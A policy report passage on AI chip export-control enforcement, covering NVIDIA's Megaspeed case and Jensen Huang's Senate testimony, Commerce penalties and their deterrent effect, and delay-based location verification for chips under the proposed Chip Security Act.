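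The relationship matters for oversight mainly because of its timing. Huang said it lasted from late 2024 until late 2025 or early 2026, according to CBS News' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang faces blistering questions on chip scandal*. During those months, Commerce asked NVIDIA for sales records, NVIDIA banned Megaspeed, and NVIDIA told reporters that all the hardware was in place. Public evidence doesn't show that Huang influenced any decision about Megaspeed, and the ban suggests that he was not protecting the company, or at least not effectively. But he did not tell the board about the relationship, so the board could not act to keep him out of those decisions.

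Huang resigned on November 12, and NVIDIA gave no reason. The company made its finance chief, Colette Kress, interim chief executive and appointed Harvey Jones as the board's first chair. The board unanimously reinstated Huang 11 days later. NVIDIA said the directors were satisfied with his candor and, after hearing from senior US officials, were confident that his return posed no national security risk. A committee of independent directors is still investigating.

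The board brought Huang back before its own investigation had finished. It also relied partly on assurances from a government that was still investigating one of NVIDIA's former customers. Huang told senators that President Trump called him twice during his absence and that Vice President JD Vance offered to put officials in touch with the board. The assurances may be correct, but these circumstances make the directors' own investigation more important.

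NVIDIA announced its management changes a week later, on November 30, including the new compliance chief and intelligence team. Its security chief also now reports directly to Huang. When NVIDIA reinstated Huang, it said the compliance officer would report to a board committee, but under the November 30 plan the officer reports to the chief executive too. That is a weakness when the chief executive has the conflict of interest, as Huang did, so the officer needs to be able to go to the independent directors without his approval. The board's new committee on national security and export controls consists only of independent directors and is hiring outside counsel.

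### From "no evidence" to an admission

In May 2025, Huang told reporters in Taipei that there was no evidence of AI chip diversion and pointed out that NVIDIA's largest systems weigh nearly two tons. On December 3, 2026, he told the Senate Banking Committee, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it."

Senator Elizabeth Warren said Huang had lied earlier. "It was not a lie," Huang answered, adding that he believed Megaspeed had not diverted chips. But his May 2025 statement covered all diversion, not just Megaspeed, and public evidence of diversion already existed. Singapore had charged three men in February with lying to server suppliers about where the machines would end up, and Chinese sellers were openly advertising controlled chips online. Commerce also asked NVIDIA for its Megaspeed records in May, though Huang may have spoken before the request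 arrived or without knowing about it. He may well have believed what he said, but he was wrong about the evidence.

Huang's testimony also raises doubts about how much he knew of the government's inquiry. Asked whether any federal official had questioned him about smuggling, he said, "Not that I recall." He also said that, as far as he knew, law enforcement had not asked him to preserve or hand over records. This fits the official timeline if the 2025 request went to NVIDIA's lawyers and never reached him, but that would mean he was poorly informed about a federal investigation of a major customer.

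Huang told senators that diversion happens further down the supply chain, after NVIDIA has sold its chips to computer manufacturers. When Senator Andy Kim asked about the companies that rent computing power from NVIDIA's customers, Huang said, "Obviously they're not my customers," and called the identity of end users "a real problem for the world, for us." His description of how NVIDIA sells chips is accurate, but NVIDIA could use its contracts with manufacturers to find out who the final buyers are.

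### The criminal cases

US prosecutors have charged 17 people or companies in six chip-smuggling investigations since Trump returned to office, according to the Department of Commerce and Department of Justice. The departments say the cases involve chips worth billions of dollars.

The largest publicly known case involves servers from Supermicro. In March 2026, federal prosecutors in New York charged three people linked to the company, including one of its founders, with conspiring to divert servers containing controlled chips to China. They alleged that a company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion of servers as part of the scheme. They did not charge Supermicro itself when they announced the case, and the company said it was cooperating. If the allegations are true, someone at Supermicro knew where the servers were going, and the case could test how far a company is responsible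 under the EAR for what its own people know.

In December 2025 the Justice Department announced guilty pleas in one of the smaller cases, from a Texas company and its owner, over a network that exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s. On the same day, Trump said NVIDIA could sell H200s to approved Chinese customers.

The smuggled chips in Epoch AI's median estimate would have cost about $7 billion to $18 billion, depending on the mix, at prices of $27,000 for an H200 or $40,000 for a B300. These cases, worth several billion dollars, could therefore involve a substantial share of the total. But an indictment usually comes a year or more after the chips have gone and doesn't recover them.

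### Who was at fault?

If prosecutors are right, buyers often lied. Singapore is also investigating whether Megaspeed misled its suppliers, and TSMC had a similar experience with Sophgo. Sellers deceived by their customers deserve some sympathy, but a check that relies on the buyer's answers will fail in the cases it is meant to catch, because anyone planning to divert chips will lie.

NVIDIA's checks on Megaspeed look weak even by that standard. It could have avoided the error in its count without Megaspeed's cooperation by requiring its hardware partners to report each serial number and final buyer. In December 2026, 17 months after NVIDIA banned Megaspeed, Huang said the company was still investigating firms linked to it, including affiliates NVIDIA had learned about from recent news reports. The ban does little if NVIDIA doesn't know which other companies belong to Megaspeed.

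The money from Megaspeed does little to explain these failures. The chips it imported in November 2025 were worth well under 1% of NVIDIA's annual revenue, and NVIDIA could easily have found another buyer. NVIDIA may have had a stronger incentive not to find diversion, because proof would have strengthened the case for restricting sales across Southeast Asia, as BIS eventually did. No public evidence shows that anyone at NVIDIA reasoned this way. A single customer can matter much more to a server maker. Supermicro's revenue was about $22 billion in its 2025 fiscal year, so $2.5 billion of orders, even spread over two years, would have been a noticeable part of its business.

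The government was slow too. Teter called Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, in late summer 2025 to ask whether the agency had played a role in Singapore's detention of Alice Huang. Commerce investigators were then told to clear any contact with NVIDIA through Kessler, according to YAC News' *U.S. officials restricted Nvidia chip-smuggling inquiry after lawyer's call* (2026). Commerce has not said who gave that instruction, and the sequence doesn't prove that NVIDIA asked for it. Commerce later paused its inquiry at the Justice Department's request, which is less suspicious because parallel investigations can interfere with each other.

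The delay in blacklisting Megaspeed is harder to excuse. The Entity List binds every company that handles American chips, while NVIDIA's "no sell" list binds only NVIDIA. If BIS had listed Megaspeed in June 2025, any server maker would have needed a license to send it the GB300s that arrived that November. Officials sometimes delay a listing to avoid alerting a company to an investigation, but BIS agents had already interviewed Megaspeed's chief executive. Senator Maria Cantwell has challenged the department's handling of the restrictions, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Justice Department Leads Criminal Probe Into Megaspeed Chip Sales* (2026). Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, whom Trump has linked to the delay, is due to testify before the Banking Committee on December 17, and the committee has authorized a subpoena in case he doesn't appear.

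## What penalties do chipmakers face, and do they deter?

BIS can fine a company up to twice the value of an illegal sale, even if the company broke the rules by mistake. People who willfully break the rules can go to prison. The maximum fine should deter most manufacturers if BIS catches a fair share of violations, but many fines have been much smaller, and BIS has few investigators. None of its largest fines so far was for AI chips.

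### What the law allows

The U.S. Code's *Penalties* section on export controls sets the maximum civil penalty for each violation at $300,000 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. Inflation adjustments have since raised the fixed sum to $374,474, according to eCFR's *Civil Monetary Penalty Adjustments for Inflation* (2026). The White House budget office canceled the 2026 increase because the 2025 government shutdown left it without the price data it needed, and Baker McKenzie's *US Inflation Adjustment for Federal Civil Monetary Penalties Nixed for 2026* confirms that the cancellation covers export controls. The fixed sum is the greater of the two only for sales below about $187,000, so the maximum for the $80 million of chips that our Malaysian company ordered is $160 million.

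The government can impose a civil fine without proving intent, but a criminal conviction requires proof that the offender acted willfully, which roughly means knowing that the conduct was illegal. A convicted individual faces up to 20 years in prison. The export control law caps criminal fines at $1 million per violation, though general sentencing law allows a court to instead fine an offender up to twice what it gained. The offender also forfeits the proceeds of the sale.

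BIS can also revoke a company's licenses or ban it from exporting controlled goods. After a criminal conviction, the ban can last ten years and extend to related companies. A chip designer that has its products made in Taiwan and sells them worldwide would probably fear this more than any fine. When BIS imposed such a ban on the Chinese telecom company ZTE in 2018, ZTE stopped most of its operations within weeks. The Trump administration lifted the ban that summer after ZTE agreed to pay another $1 billion.

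### What companies have paid

The GlobalFoundries figures below come from Manufacturing Dive, and the others from BIS's own announcements.

| Company | What it sold, and to whom | Value of shipments | BIS penalty | Penalty ÷ value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seagate, 2023 | Hard drives to Huawei | $1,105 million | $300 million | 0.27 |
| GlobalFoundries, 2024 | Wafers to a SMIC subsidiary | $17.1 million | $0.5 million | 0.03 |
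| Cadence, 2025 | Chip design tools to a Chinese military university | $45.3 million | $95 million | 2.1 |
| Applied Materials, 2026 | Chipmaking machines to SMIC | $126 million | $252 million | 2.0 |
| Bosch, 2026 | Sensors and software to Huawei | $72.4 million | $36.2 million | 0.5 |

Seagate's $300 million penalty is the largest the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has imposed on its own, but the maximum would have been about $2.2 billion. According to *BIS Imposes $300 Million Penalty Against Seagate Technology LLC* (2023), Seagate's only two competitors stopped selling to Huawei when the rules changed in 2020. Seagate kept selling, became Huawei's only supplier of hard drives and shipped 7.4 million. BIS estimated that the fine was more than twice Seagate's net profit on the sales. It also imposed a five-year export ban but suspended it.

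Cadence's case was the most serious because its employees knew who the customer was. They sold design tools to the National University of Defense Technology through an alias. According to the Department of Justice's *Cadence Design Systems Agrees To Plead Guilty And Pay Over $140 Million*, Cadence's head of sales in China told colleagues in 2015 to use the alias in English and write the university's name only in Chinese characters. Cadence's total penalties, including the criminal ones, were about 3.1 times the value of the exports.

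Applied Materials sent ion implanters to its Korean subsidiary for assembly and then on to China. These machines fire charged atoms into silicon to change how it conducts electricity. Applied Materials (2026) blamed a "misunderstanding" of the regulations, but BIS still imposed the maximum penalty, $252 million. BIS also required audits of the company's export compliance, and the managers responsible no longer work there (Bureau of Industry and Security's *Applied Materials to Pay $252 Million Penalty to BIS* (2026)).

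Bosch reported its own violations, and Holland & Knight (2026) attributes a 50% reduction in the fine to its disclosure and cooperation. Otherwise, BIS would presumably have asked for about $72 million. At that discount, a company that discovers its own violation can expect to save money by disclosing it if it thinks BIS is more than 50% likely to find out anyway. If the company would otherwise face the maximum fine and could still get Bosch's terms by disclosing, the threshold falls to 25%.

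Prosecutors also dropped their case against Bosch, on the condition that it give up its $11.4 million of pre-tax profit. BIS and the prosecutors credited each other's penalties, so Bosch paid a total of about $36 million. The Department of Justice's *Robert Bosch GmbH* (2026) letter says Bosch's compliance staff were "ill-equipped" to advise on the foreign direct product rule, and that Bosch has since added 66 people to its compliance organization. But some of the conduct looks worse than a misunderstanding of the rule. Crowell & Moring's *DOJ's National Security Division Announces First Declination Under New Corporate Enforcement Policy* describes a senior manager who deflected questions from Bosch's own compliance team, and a managing director who told that manager to keep control of the answers.

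### How likely does a penalty have to be?

Suppose a seller cares only about profit and considers a forbidden sale worth $100 million. At a profit margin of 70%, close to NVIDIA's gross margin in recent years, it would make $70 million. The maximum civil fine is $200 million. If the chance of a penalty is 35%, the expected fine is also $70 million, so the fine deters the seller only when the chance is higher than that. In general:

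break-even chance = profit margin ÷ (fine ÷ value of the sale)

| Case | Margin | Fine ÷ value | Break-even chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip seller, maximum civil fine | 70% | 2.0 | 35% |
| Chip seller, maximum fine and forfeited proceeds | 70% | 3.0 | 23% |
| Chip seller, fine at Bosch's ratio | 70% | 0.5 | None (140%) |
| Bosch | 16% | 0.5 | 32% |

A fine at Bosch's ratio would leave a chip seller with a $20 million profit even if BIS caught it every time. The same ratio can deter a sensor maker because sensor margins are much lower. Prosecutors' demand for the profits therefore matters more for AI chips than it did for Bosch, and BIS should be careful about giving large discounts on fines.

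The model overstates the temptation for a company like NVIDIA while chips are scarce. If NVIDIA can sell the same chips legally, an illegal sale gains it only the difference in price. If the forbidden buyer offers 10% more than the legal one, the break-even chance of being penalized is about 5%. The model also leaves out the loss of export privileges, damage to the company's reputation and strained relations with the agency that licenses its other sales. Together, these could easily outweigh the fine. But the US government depends on NVIDIA, so the threat of a full export ban on the company is hard to believe.

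The break-even calculation also omits factors that weaken deterrence. Applied Materials shipped its machines in 2021 and 2022 and paid its fine in 2026. If a company discounts future costs by 10% a year, a fine four years away counts for about a third less, which raises the break-even chance from 35% to 51%. The people who make the sale may also have different incentives from the company. Cadence's sales staff in China earned commissions, while Cadence paid the fine years later. A smuggler's shell company can close before BIS fines it, so the threat of prison has to deter the people behind it.

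Nobody knows how likely a penalty is. By Epoch AI's median estimate, nearly half of the smuggled chips have been discovered, but finding chips is much easier than penalizing the company that sold them. For chip designers and foundries, the chance of a penalty looks well below 35% so far, partly because a seller deceived by a customer may not have broken the law. Cases also take a long time. In February 2026, Bill Huizenga complained that Congress was still waiting to learn TSMC's penalty over the chips that ended up with Huawei (*South and Central Asia Subcommittee Chairman Bill Huizenga Delivers Opening Remarks*).

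### Have the fines changed behavior?

The evidence on whether penalties deter chipmakers is mixed. Seagate's two competitors stopped selling to Huawei without being fined, so the rule alone was enough for them. Bosch kept selling to Huawei until September 2024, 17 months after BIS fined Seagate a record amount over the same rule and the same customer. TSMC and Samsung paused shipments as soon as the November 2026 rule took effect. TSMC already faces a possible billion-dollar penalty, so it has good reason to be cautious.

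BIS says enforcement has improved greatly. In *FY27 BIS Budget*, Kessler (2026) told Congress that too many companies used to treat export controls as "a cost of doing business", and that this had changed "dramatically". His evidence was mostly the rise in penalties from $16 million in 2024 to $324 million in 2025, counting criminal cases. By July 2026, administrative penalties for the year were already double those of 2025.

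These totals depend heavily on single cases. Administrative penalties were $108 million in 2025, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) *Annual Report to Congress, Fiscal Year 2025*, and Cadence paid $95 million of that. The other cases came to about $13 million, not much more than the $10 million total for 2024. Applied Materials' fine alone was more than twice the 2025 total. The 2024 total was also an unusually low baseline, since Seagate's fine in 2023 was nearly as large as the whole 2025 total. BIS has clearly become tougher on the big cases it wins, but these figures are weak evidence of whether it catches more violators.

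### A small agency with less time for questions

BIS's enforcement unit had $122 million and 299 positions in the 2026 fiscal year to police every kind of controlled export. The maximum fine for our one Malaysian order is larger than the unit's budget. Only 25 of its officials work abroad. Kessler said the unit had more cases and leads than it could handle and asked Congress for $301 million, 669 positions and 65 officials overseas. In the 2025 fiscal year the agency completed 1,840 checks on buyers and end users in 73 countries, nearly all after the goods had shipped.

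Officials argue that more investigators would pay for themselves. In *Strengthening Export Control Enforcement*, Peters (2026) told Congress that his enforcement unit cost $87 million in the 2025 fiscal year and brought in about $278 million in penalties, forfeitures and restitution. This is a reasonable argument for a bigger budget, but revenue is a poor basis for choosing cases, because large companies can pay and smugglers often can't. GAO has found that BIS has no long-term plan for how many staff it needs.

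While penalties have gone up, BIS has been talking less to the companies it regulates. In March 2025 Kessler urged staff to limit conversations with exporters to pending license applications, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Industry Preparing for Tighter China Restrictions, Penalties as Questions Surround BIS Policy* (2025). CSIS's *Trump Administration Ratchets Up Export Control Penalties* and Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* both describe a decline in outreach. Still, BIS answered 35,516 phone and email inquiries in the 2025 fiscal year, about 15% more than the year before, though the increase may mean that more companies were confused.

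Larger fines don't help companies that want to comply but have misread the rules, whereas training might. Bosch's compliance staff, for example, wrongly believed that the foreign direct product rule didn't cover software. Most of the money that BIS has requested would go to enforcement, and Sheppard Mullin's *More Guards, No Guides* criticizes the lack of guidance.

### Higher fines and rewards for whistleblowers

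The House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced a group of export control bills in April 2026, according to Roll Call's *Lutnick urges boost for trade enforcement at BIS* (2026). CSIS noted in September that pending legislation could raise fines further. Peters told Congress that current fines are "not enough to punish and deter bad actors", pointing out that the law on arms exports allows about $1.2 million per violation, compared with $374,000 for BIS.

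Raising the fixed sum to $1.2 million would barely affect AI chip sales, because twice the value of a large order is already far more than that. Raising the multiple to three times the value of the sale would help more, lowering the break-even chance for our chip seller from 35% to 23%. Peters also asked for a longer statute of limitations, according to Mondaq's *BIS Budget Request (FY2027)*. BIS normally has five years to bring a case, and a complicated case can take most of that time.

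Whistleblower rewards would instead make a penalty more likely. The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, which Senators Mike Rounds and Mark Warner introduced in 2025, would set up a reward program at BIS. The Securities and Exchange Commission already pays informants 10–30% of what it collects in cases worth more than $1 million. At those rates, an informant in the Applied Materials case could have earned $25 million to $76 million. Several Cadence employees saw emails that would have proved the case against the company years earlier, and a reward might have persuaded one of them to come forward. Companies would also have more reason to confess before an employee reported them.

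The main objection to a whistleblower program is that BIS already has more leads than it can follow up, and rewards would attract weak tips as well as good ones. The program would therefore need more investigators to be of much use. Congress also has little time, because any bill it doesn't pass by early January 2027 has to be reintroduced in the next Congress.

### Taiwan, Singapore and Malaysia

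Other governments can arrest people American agents cannot easily reach. Taiwan matters most because its companies build so many of the servers. In October 2026 it announced that it would add AI servers and the latest chips to its list of controlled exports. Under its Foreign Trade Act, smugglers would face up to five years in prison, a fine of about $92,500, or both, according to Tom's Hardware's *Taiwan targets illicit AI server exports to China with five-year prison terms*. As of mid-October the controls had not taken effect. The fine is roughly the price of two B300s, so prison terms would have to provide nearly all the deterrence. Taiwan's economy minister, Kung Ming-hsin, linked the plan to commitments in a trade agreement with the United States.

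Singapore doesn't generally enforce other countries' export controls, so its prosecutors have used fraud law. In February 2025 they charged three men with lying to server suppliers, an offense that carries up to 20 years in prison, four times the maximum in Taiwan's plan. But fraud requires a lie, so prosecutors may have no victim if the supplier knows where the servers are going.

Malaysia has required a permit to export or transship American AI chips since July 2025. Its officials can therefore charge smugglers under local law, though a smuggler can avoid applying for the permit by declaring a false destination. The November 2026 rule gives both governments another reason to prosecute. BIS says it may lower the export control status of countries that tolerate evasion and add the people and companies involved to the Entity List.

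## Can an AI chip prove where it is, and should makers have to provide this?

An AI chip can prove that it is within a certain distance of a computer at a known location. This is often enough to show that the chip isn't in China, but it doesn't reveal the chip's address or who is using it. NVIDIA offers a tool that works partly this way, and in November 2026 it said it would require many cloud companies outside the United States to use it. The Chip Security Act, which Congress was close to passing in early December, would require some kind of location check for exported AI chips.

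### How a fast reply limits distance

IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a 2024 paper from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, describes the method, known as delay-based or ping-based location verification:

1. A trusted server at a known location sends the chip a random number, called a challenge.
2. The chip signs the number with a secret key that no other chip has, and sends back the result.
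3. The server checks the signature and measures how long the exchange took.

Light travels through optical fiber at about 200,000 km per second, or 200 km per millisecond. The message has to go out and back, so each millisecond of the round trip allows a distance of at most 100 km:

maximum distance (km) = 100 × round-trip time (milliseconds)

If a server in Singapore gets a reply from a chip within 8 milliseconds, the chip is at most 800 km away. The nearest part of mainland China is more than 2,000 km from Singapore, so the chip can't be there. A reply from the mainland would take over 20 milliseconds even through a perfectly straight cable.

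Radio signals travel faster than light in fiber, at about 300,000 km per second. A cautious official could use that speed instead, which raises the limit to 150 km per millisecond of round-trip time. The chip would then be within 1,200 km of Singapore, and mainland China would still be out of range.

The same reply can't show which country the chip is in. Kuala Lumpur is about 300 km from Singapore, so a chip licensed for one city could be in the other. Officials can narrow the area by measuring from several servers and seeing where the circles overlap, as *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes. Even then, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) estimates that the method is accurate to about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs*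 (2026).

Checking that a chip is in a place near China requires a closer server and a faster reply. Seoul is about 600 km from the Chinese city of Qingdao, so a server in Seoul can rule out that a chip is in Qingdao only if the chip's reply arrives in less than 6 milliseconds.

### Why a slow reply proves little

A reply that takes 30 milliseconds to reach Singapore could have come from southern China, but it could also have come from the building next door. Internet traffic often takes detours. In one example from IAPS, a message from Moscow to New York traveled 11,050 km to cover about 7,500 km. Congestion and the time the chip takes to sign the challenge add more delay. An owner can also slow a reply down on purpose, but this can only make the chip look farther away. A slow reply is therefore a reason to test the chip again, and perhaps to visit the site.

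After some experiments with real internet timings, IAPS thought that a strict limit on reply time, based on the speed of light in a vacuum, might fail to confirm more than half of the chips that were where they should be. Officials can allow more time, but *5G CATS* (2026) points out that each extra millisecond lets a smuggler put a chip about 100 km farther away along a fiber line. A smuggler could also lease a private line that avoids the usual detours, so that a distant chip replies as quickly as a nearby one on the ordinary internet. A few extra milliseconds do little harm in Singapore, but they could make the test useless in northern Vietnam, which borders China.

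*5G CATS* proposes measuring the delay over a 5G mobile network, where timing can be more predictable. In a simulation, the variation in delay fell to 2.6 milliseconds, and the system rejected every attempt to pass messages to a chip 300 km away. The design also has to guard against real attackers, who might set up a radio that imitates the mobile network.

### Why the key has to stay in the chip

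The signature is a form of remote attestation, in which a chip sends a distant party a signed message that proves the chip's identity and the state of its software. Without it, any computer in Singapore could answer in place of a chip in Shenzhen. The random challenge also stops a smuggler from replaying an old reply.

A smuggler could put a computer in Singapore that forwards each challenge to a chip in Shenzhen. An 8-millisecond limit would catch this, because Shenzhen is about 2,600 km away and the round trip takes at least 26 milliseconds by fiber. But if the smuggler could copy the key out of the chip, the computer in Singapore could sign the challenge itself and reply almost immediately, so the chip would pass the timing test wherever it was.

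*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) argues that better physical protection for a chip's key would make location checks much more trustworthy than they are on existing chips. If this protection requires new chips, it will probably take at least two years, according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025). Existing protection may still deter ordinary smugglers, because each chip has its own key and someone diverting 2,000 chips would have to extract 2,000 keys.

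The servers need protection too. Avellar and Grunewald (2026) warn in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* that an attacker who takes over a server can report false times.

### What if the chip doesn't answer?

A chip can respond only when it is switched on and connected. The method therefore can't follow chips through warehouses and ports, where smugglers often divert them, and a smuggler in Shenzhen can keep a chip off the internet. Officials would mostly detect smuggling when chips that should be in a data center never responded or stopped responding.

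If 500 of the 2,000 B300s that the Malaysian company ordered stop responding, the company may say that they broke. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 NVIDIA chips at an American supercomputing center, which replaced about 0.45% of them a year. At that rate, the Malaysian company would replace about nine chips a year, so it would need a good explanation for 500 failures.

A location check works only if somebody has a list of every chip and where it should be. NVIDIA's count of Megaspeed's chips was 50,000 too low, and a location check would have missed those chips if nobody knew to look for them. A register that records each chip at the factory and at every later sale would help as much as the timing test.

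### How well has it worked in tests?

Researchers have published few field results. Avellar and Grunewald report that a rudimentary version has worked on NVIDIA's H100 but give no measurements.

*Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) describes a location test on a chip in a commercial data center, using reply times to 169 computers around the world. The times were consistent with the chip's true location and ruled out nine of the 11 false locations the researchers tried, but not the other two. One computer reported an impossibly short time, apparently because its operator had registered it in the wrong place. The researchers could discard that result because it disagreed with the others.

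This is encouraging evidence that the method works on an ordinary network, but weaker evidence of how it would perform against a company trying to cheat.

### How do other methods compare?

| Method | Accuracy | Cost | How someone could deceive it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPS | About 3–100 m, with a clear signal | Low, but needs a receiver | Broadcast a false signal |
| Owner's declaration | Exact address, if true | Very low | Lie |
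| Ordinary software telemetry | Often the country or city | Very low | Route traffic through another country |
| Reply times | Tens to hundreds of km | Moderate | Extract the key or take over a server |
| Physical inspection | Exact room, on the day of the visit | High | Show fake servers or borrow real ones |

GPS, the most familiar option, relies on signals that are too weak to get through data center walls, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. The signals are also easy to fake, and IAPS cites researchers who did it with about $200 of equipment. Ordinary telemetry, such as a report of the chip's internet address, can also be faked because the owner controls the network and often the software that sends the report.

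Inspectors can see the actual machines, but they can be fooled too. Prosecutors in the Supermicro case allege that the defendants filled a site with non-working replica servers that carried copied labels and serial numbers. One defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm during the inspection. Inspectors could detect such replicas by switching on a few machines and asking the chips to sign a challenge.

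Avellar and Grunewald also suggest asking owners to send randomly chosen chips to a nearby US embassy within 24 to 48 hours. If 500 of the Malaysian company's 2,000 chips were missing and officials asked for ten, the chance that the company still had all ten would be about 6%. Avellar and Grunewald rate this method as highly effective, but CSET's researchers rejected mail-in checks as not secure enough. For example, a smuggler could send a different chip with a copied serial number, though a signed reply from the chip would expose the swap.

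CSET's researchers looked for methods that were verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable, and found that only reply times and physical inspections met all four criteria. They also modeled more than 10 million scenarios with different assumptions. Jacob Feldgoise of CSET told Tavenner in *Should We Track AI Chips?* that inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than reply times did. Inspectors would still have to follow up on suspicious results, so the best system would probably use both.

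Reply-time checks look affordable. IAPS estimated in 2024 that a simple system would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. Avellar and Grunewald estimated that the firmware would cost under $1 million and the server network $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. Even $12.5 million is only about $2 for each of the 5.9 million AI chips that Epoch AI expects NVIDIA to make in 2026.

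### What does NVIDIA's Fleet Intelligence do?

NVIDIA announced Fleet Intelligence in December 2025 as an optional tool for customers. The Standard's *Nvidia builds location verification tech that could help fight chip smuggling* describes software that tracks a chip's performance and uses delays in communication with NVIDIA-run servers to indicate which country the chip is in. The software also uses the security features that let a chip sign messages about itself.

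*Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that the tool is free and open source. A data center operator can use it to see all its chips on one screen, monitor their health and check cryptographically that nobody has tampered with them. These functions give honest customers a reason to install it even if they don't care about export controls.

NVIDIA said in November 2026 that the tool covered more than 100,000 data center chips, which is less than 2% of the AI chips Epoch AI expects NVIDIA to make this year. The new requirement for neoclouds outside the United States is meant to help them show BIS auditors where their chips are. The Malaysian company in our example would presumably have to install the tool.

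Voltgrid News notes that NVIDIA gave no start date, no list of chip models and no penalty for refusing. It also reports that, according to NVIDIA, the signed reports work only on Blackwell chips and the newer Vera Rubin chips. If so, Fleet Intelligence can't provide them for H200s, although the H100 prototype suggests that older chips could support some kind of location check. The requirement doesn't cover buyers that aren't neoclouds, such as a shell company that claims to be building a data center for its own use.

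AMD and Intel already have some of the technology they would need to verify a chip's location. Their server processors support remote attestation (SEV-SNP on AMD, TDX on Intel), which lets a customer check that a machine is genuine and is running the expected software. These features don't measure where the machine is. An older Intel feature can sign a location label stored in a server, but an administrator writes the label, so it only records what the owner declares. Neither company appears to offer an equivalent of Fleet Intelligence for its AI chips. Avellar and Grunewald think that AMD, like NVIDIA, could add delay-based checks through a firmware update.

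### What would the Chip Security Act require?

Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* says the introduced version covered AI chips and computers under export control classifications 3A090 and 4A090. It would have required these products to have "chip security mechanisms" before export, and exporters to report credible evidence of diversion, tampering or unauthorized use.

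The House Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously approved a revised version of the Chip Security Act in March 2026. Rehman (2026) quotes its main provision in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*. Within a year of enactment, the Commerce Department would have to require a security mechanism for covered chips that companies export, re-export or transfer within a foreign country. The mechanism would have to allow "reliable verification" of whether a chip had been illegally diverted, as far as practicable. Read literally, the provision wouldn't cover a chip that was already in a foreign data center and stayed there with the same owner.

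The revised bill lets the Commerce Department choose software, firmware or hardware mechanisms, or physical measures such as "periodic on-site audits". The department could therefore carry out the law through inspections and inventories without asking NVIDIA to change its chips.

Rehman, a blogger who says she has no legal background, makes two good criticisms. Periodic audits don't have to be random, so a company might have time to borrow chips or prepare fake ones before inspectors arrive. She also thinks a year is too long, and the original bill had shorter deadlines. But Avellar and Grunewald estimate that these methods would take about a year to introduce. The department could also act before the deadline, starting with NVIDIA's newest chips, which already support signed reports.

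The Chip Security Act, like the MATCH Act, is now attached to the annual defense bill. The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026) reported on December 9 that the House's final version included both and that Congress was on track to pass the package within days. Faisal describes the Chip Security Act provision as requiring either location tracking or inventory monitoring. If the final text keeps the one-year deadline and the president signs the bill in December, the Commerce Department will have until December 2027 to impose the requirement.

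### Did NVIDIA think the requirement was feasible?

The Semiconductor Industry Association, the chip industry's main trade group, opposed the bill in March 2026. The association, whose members include NVIDIA, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible".

Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and one of the bill's sponsors, told MIT Technology Review that NVIDIA had said something different in private. When he discussed the technical details with its representatives, he said, their reaction was "yeah, of course we can do this". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip-Tracking Mandates Are Feasible* (2026), which summarizes the interview, reports that they never put this in writing and that NVIDIA didn't respond to the magazine's request for comment.

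Foster has an interest in the bill's success, and nobody from NVIDIA has confirmed his account. But he is a former physicist who has designed chips, so he understands the subject better than most politicians. Independent experts told Reuters he was right that NVIDIA's chips already contained much of the necessary technology. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that supports the bill, also quotes NVIDIA as saying that location verification through software is "technically feasible to develop". The strongest evidence is Fleet Intelligence, a tool that can indicate a chip's country, which NVIDIA announced three months before its trade group called location verification requirements potentially infeasible.

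The association's objection is stronger if it means nobody has shown that these checks work on millions of chips, against owners who want to cheat. Neither the field test nor the H100 prototype shows that they do. But the bill requires verification only as far as practicable and lets companies use inspections, which BIS has done for years. That requirement seems feasible, though meeting it could be expensive or ineffective.

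### Should every maker have to provide it?

A voluntary tool works best on customers who have no reason to avoid it. If only NVIDIA required location checks, a smuggler could buy from AMD, and NVIDIA would have a commercial reason to loosen its checks. A law would remove that problem for American designers and cover buyers that NVIDIA's own requirement leaves out.

Some critics think the whole approach is misguided. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* argues that the proposal doesn't fit the way companies actually build, deploy and move chips. Foreign customers may also worry that an American company or agency could spy on them through the channel that reports a chip's location. China's internet regulator has already raised similar concerns about the H20.

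The privacy concern seems manageable, because a reply time reveals little beyond a rough distance. A chip could also measure its own distance from a server and report only that it was in an allowed area. Customers would have to trust that the firmware did nothing else, but publishing the code and letting outside experts examine it would help build that trust.

False alarms could be a bigger problem. If officials checked a million chips every month and 1% failed, they would have 10,000 failures to explain each time. BIS completed only 1,840 end-use checks of all kinds in its 2025 fiscal year. Failures would often come in groups, since a bad connection can affect a whole data center, so BIS might have to contact only dozens of operators. It would still need more staff, and it shouldn't treat a single slow reply as evidence of a crime.

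CSET's *Tracking AI Chips* suggests letting companies try different methods before BIS decides whether to require a particular one. It also recommends making a single organization responsible for knowing where each chip should be, even after several sales, and having an independent operator certified by BIS run the servers. That seems wise, because a chip designer might lose sales if it finds smuggling, so it shouldn't be the only one looking. NVIDIA told reporters in 2025 that it had accounted for all of Megaspeed's hardware, but a federal indictment now alleges that Megaspeed helped divert AI technology to China, according to The Business Times.

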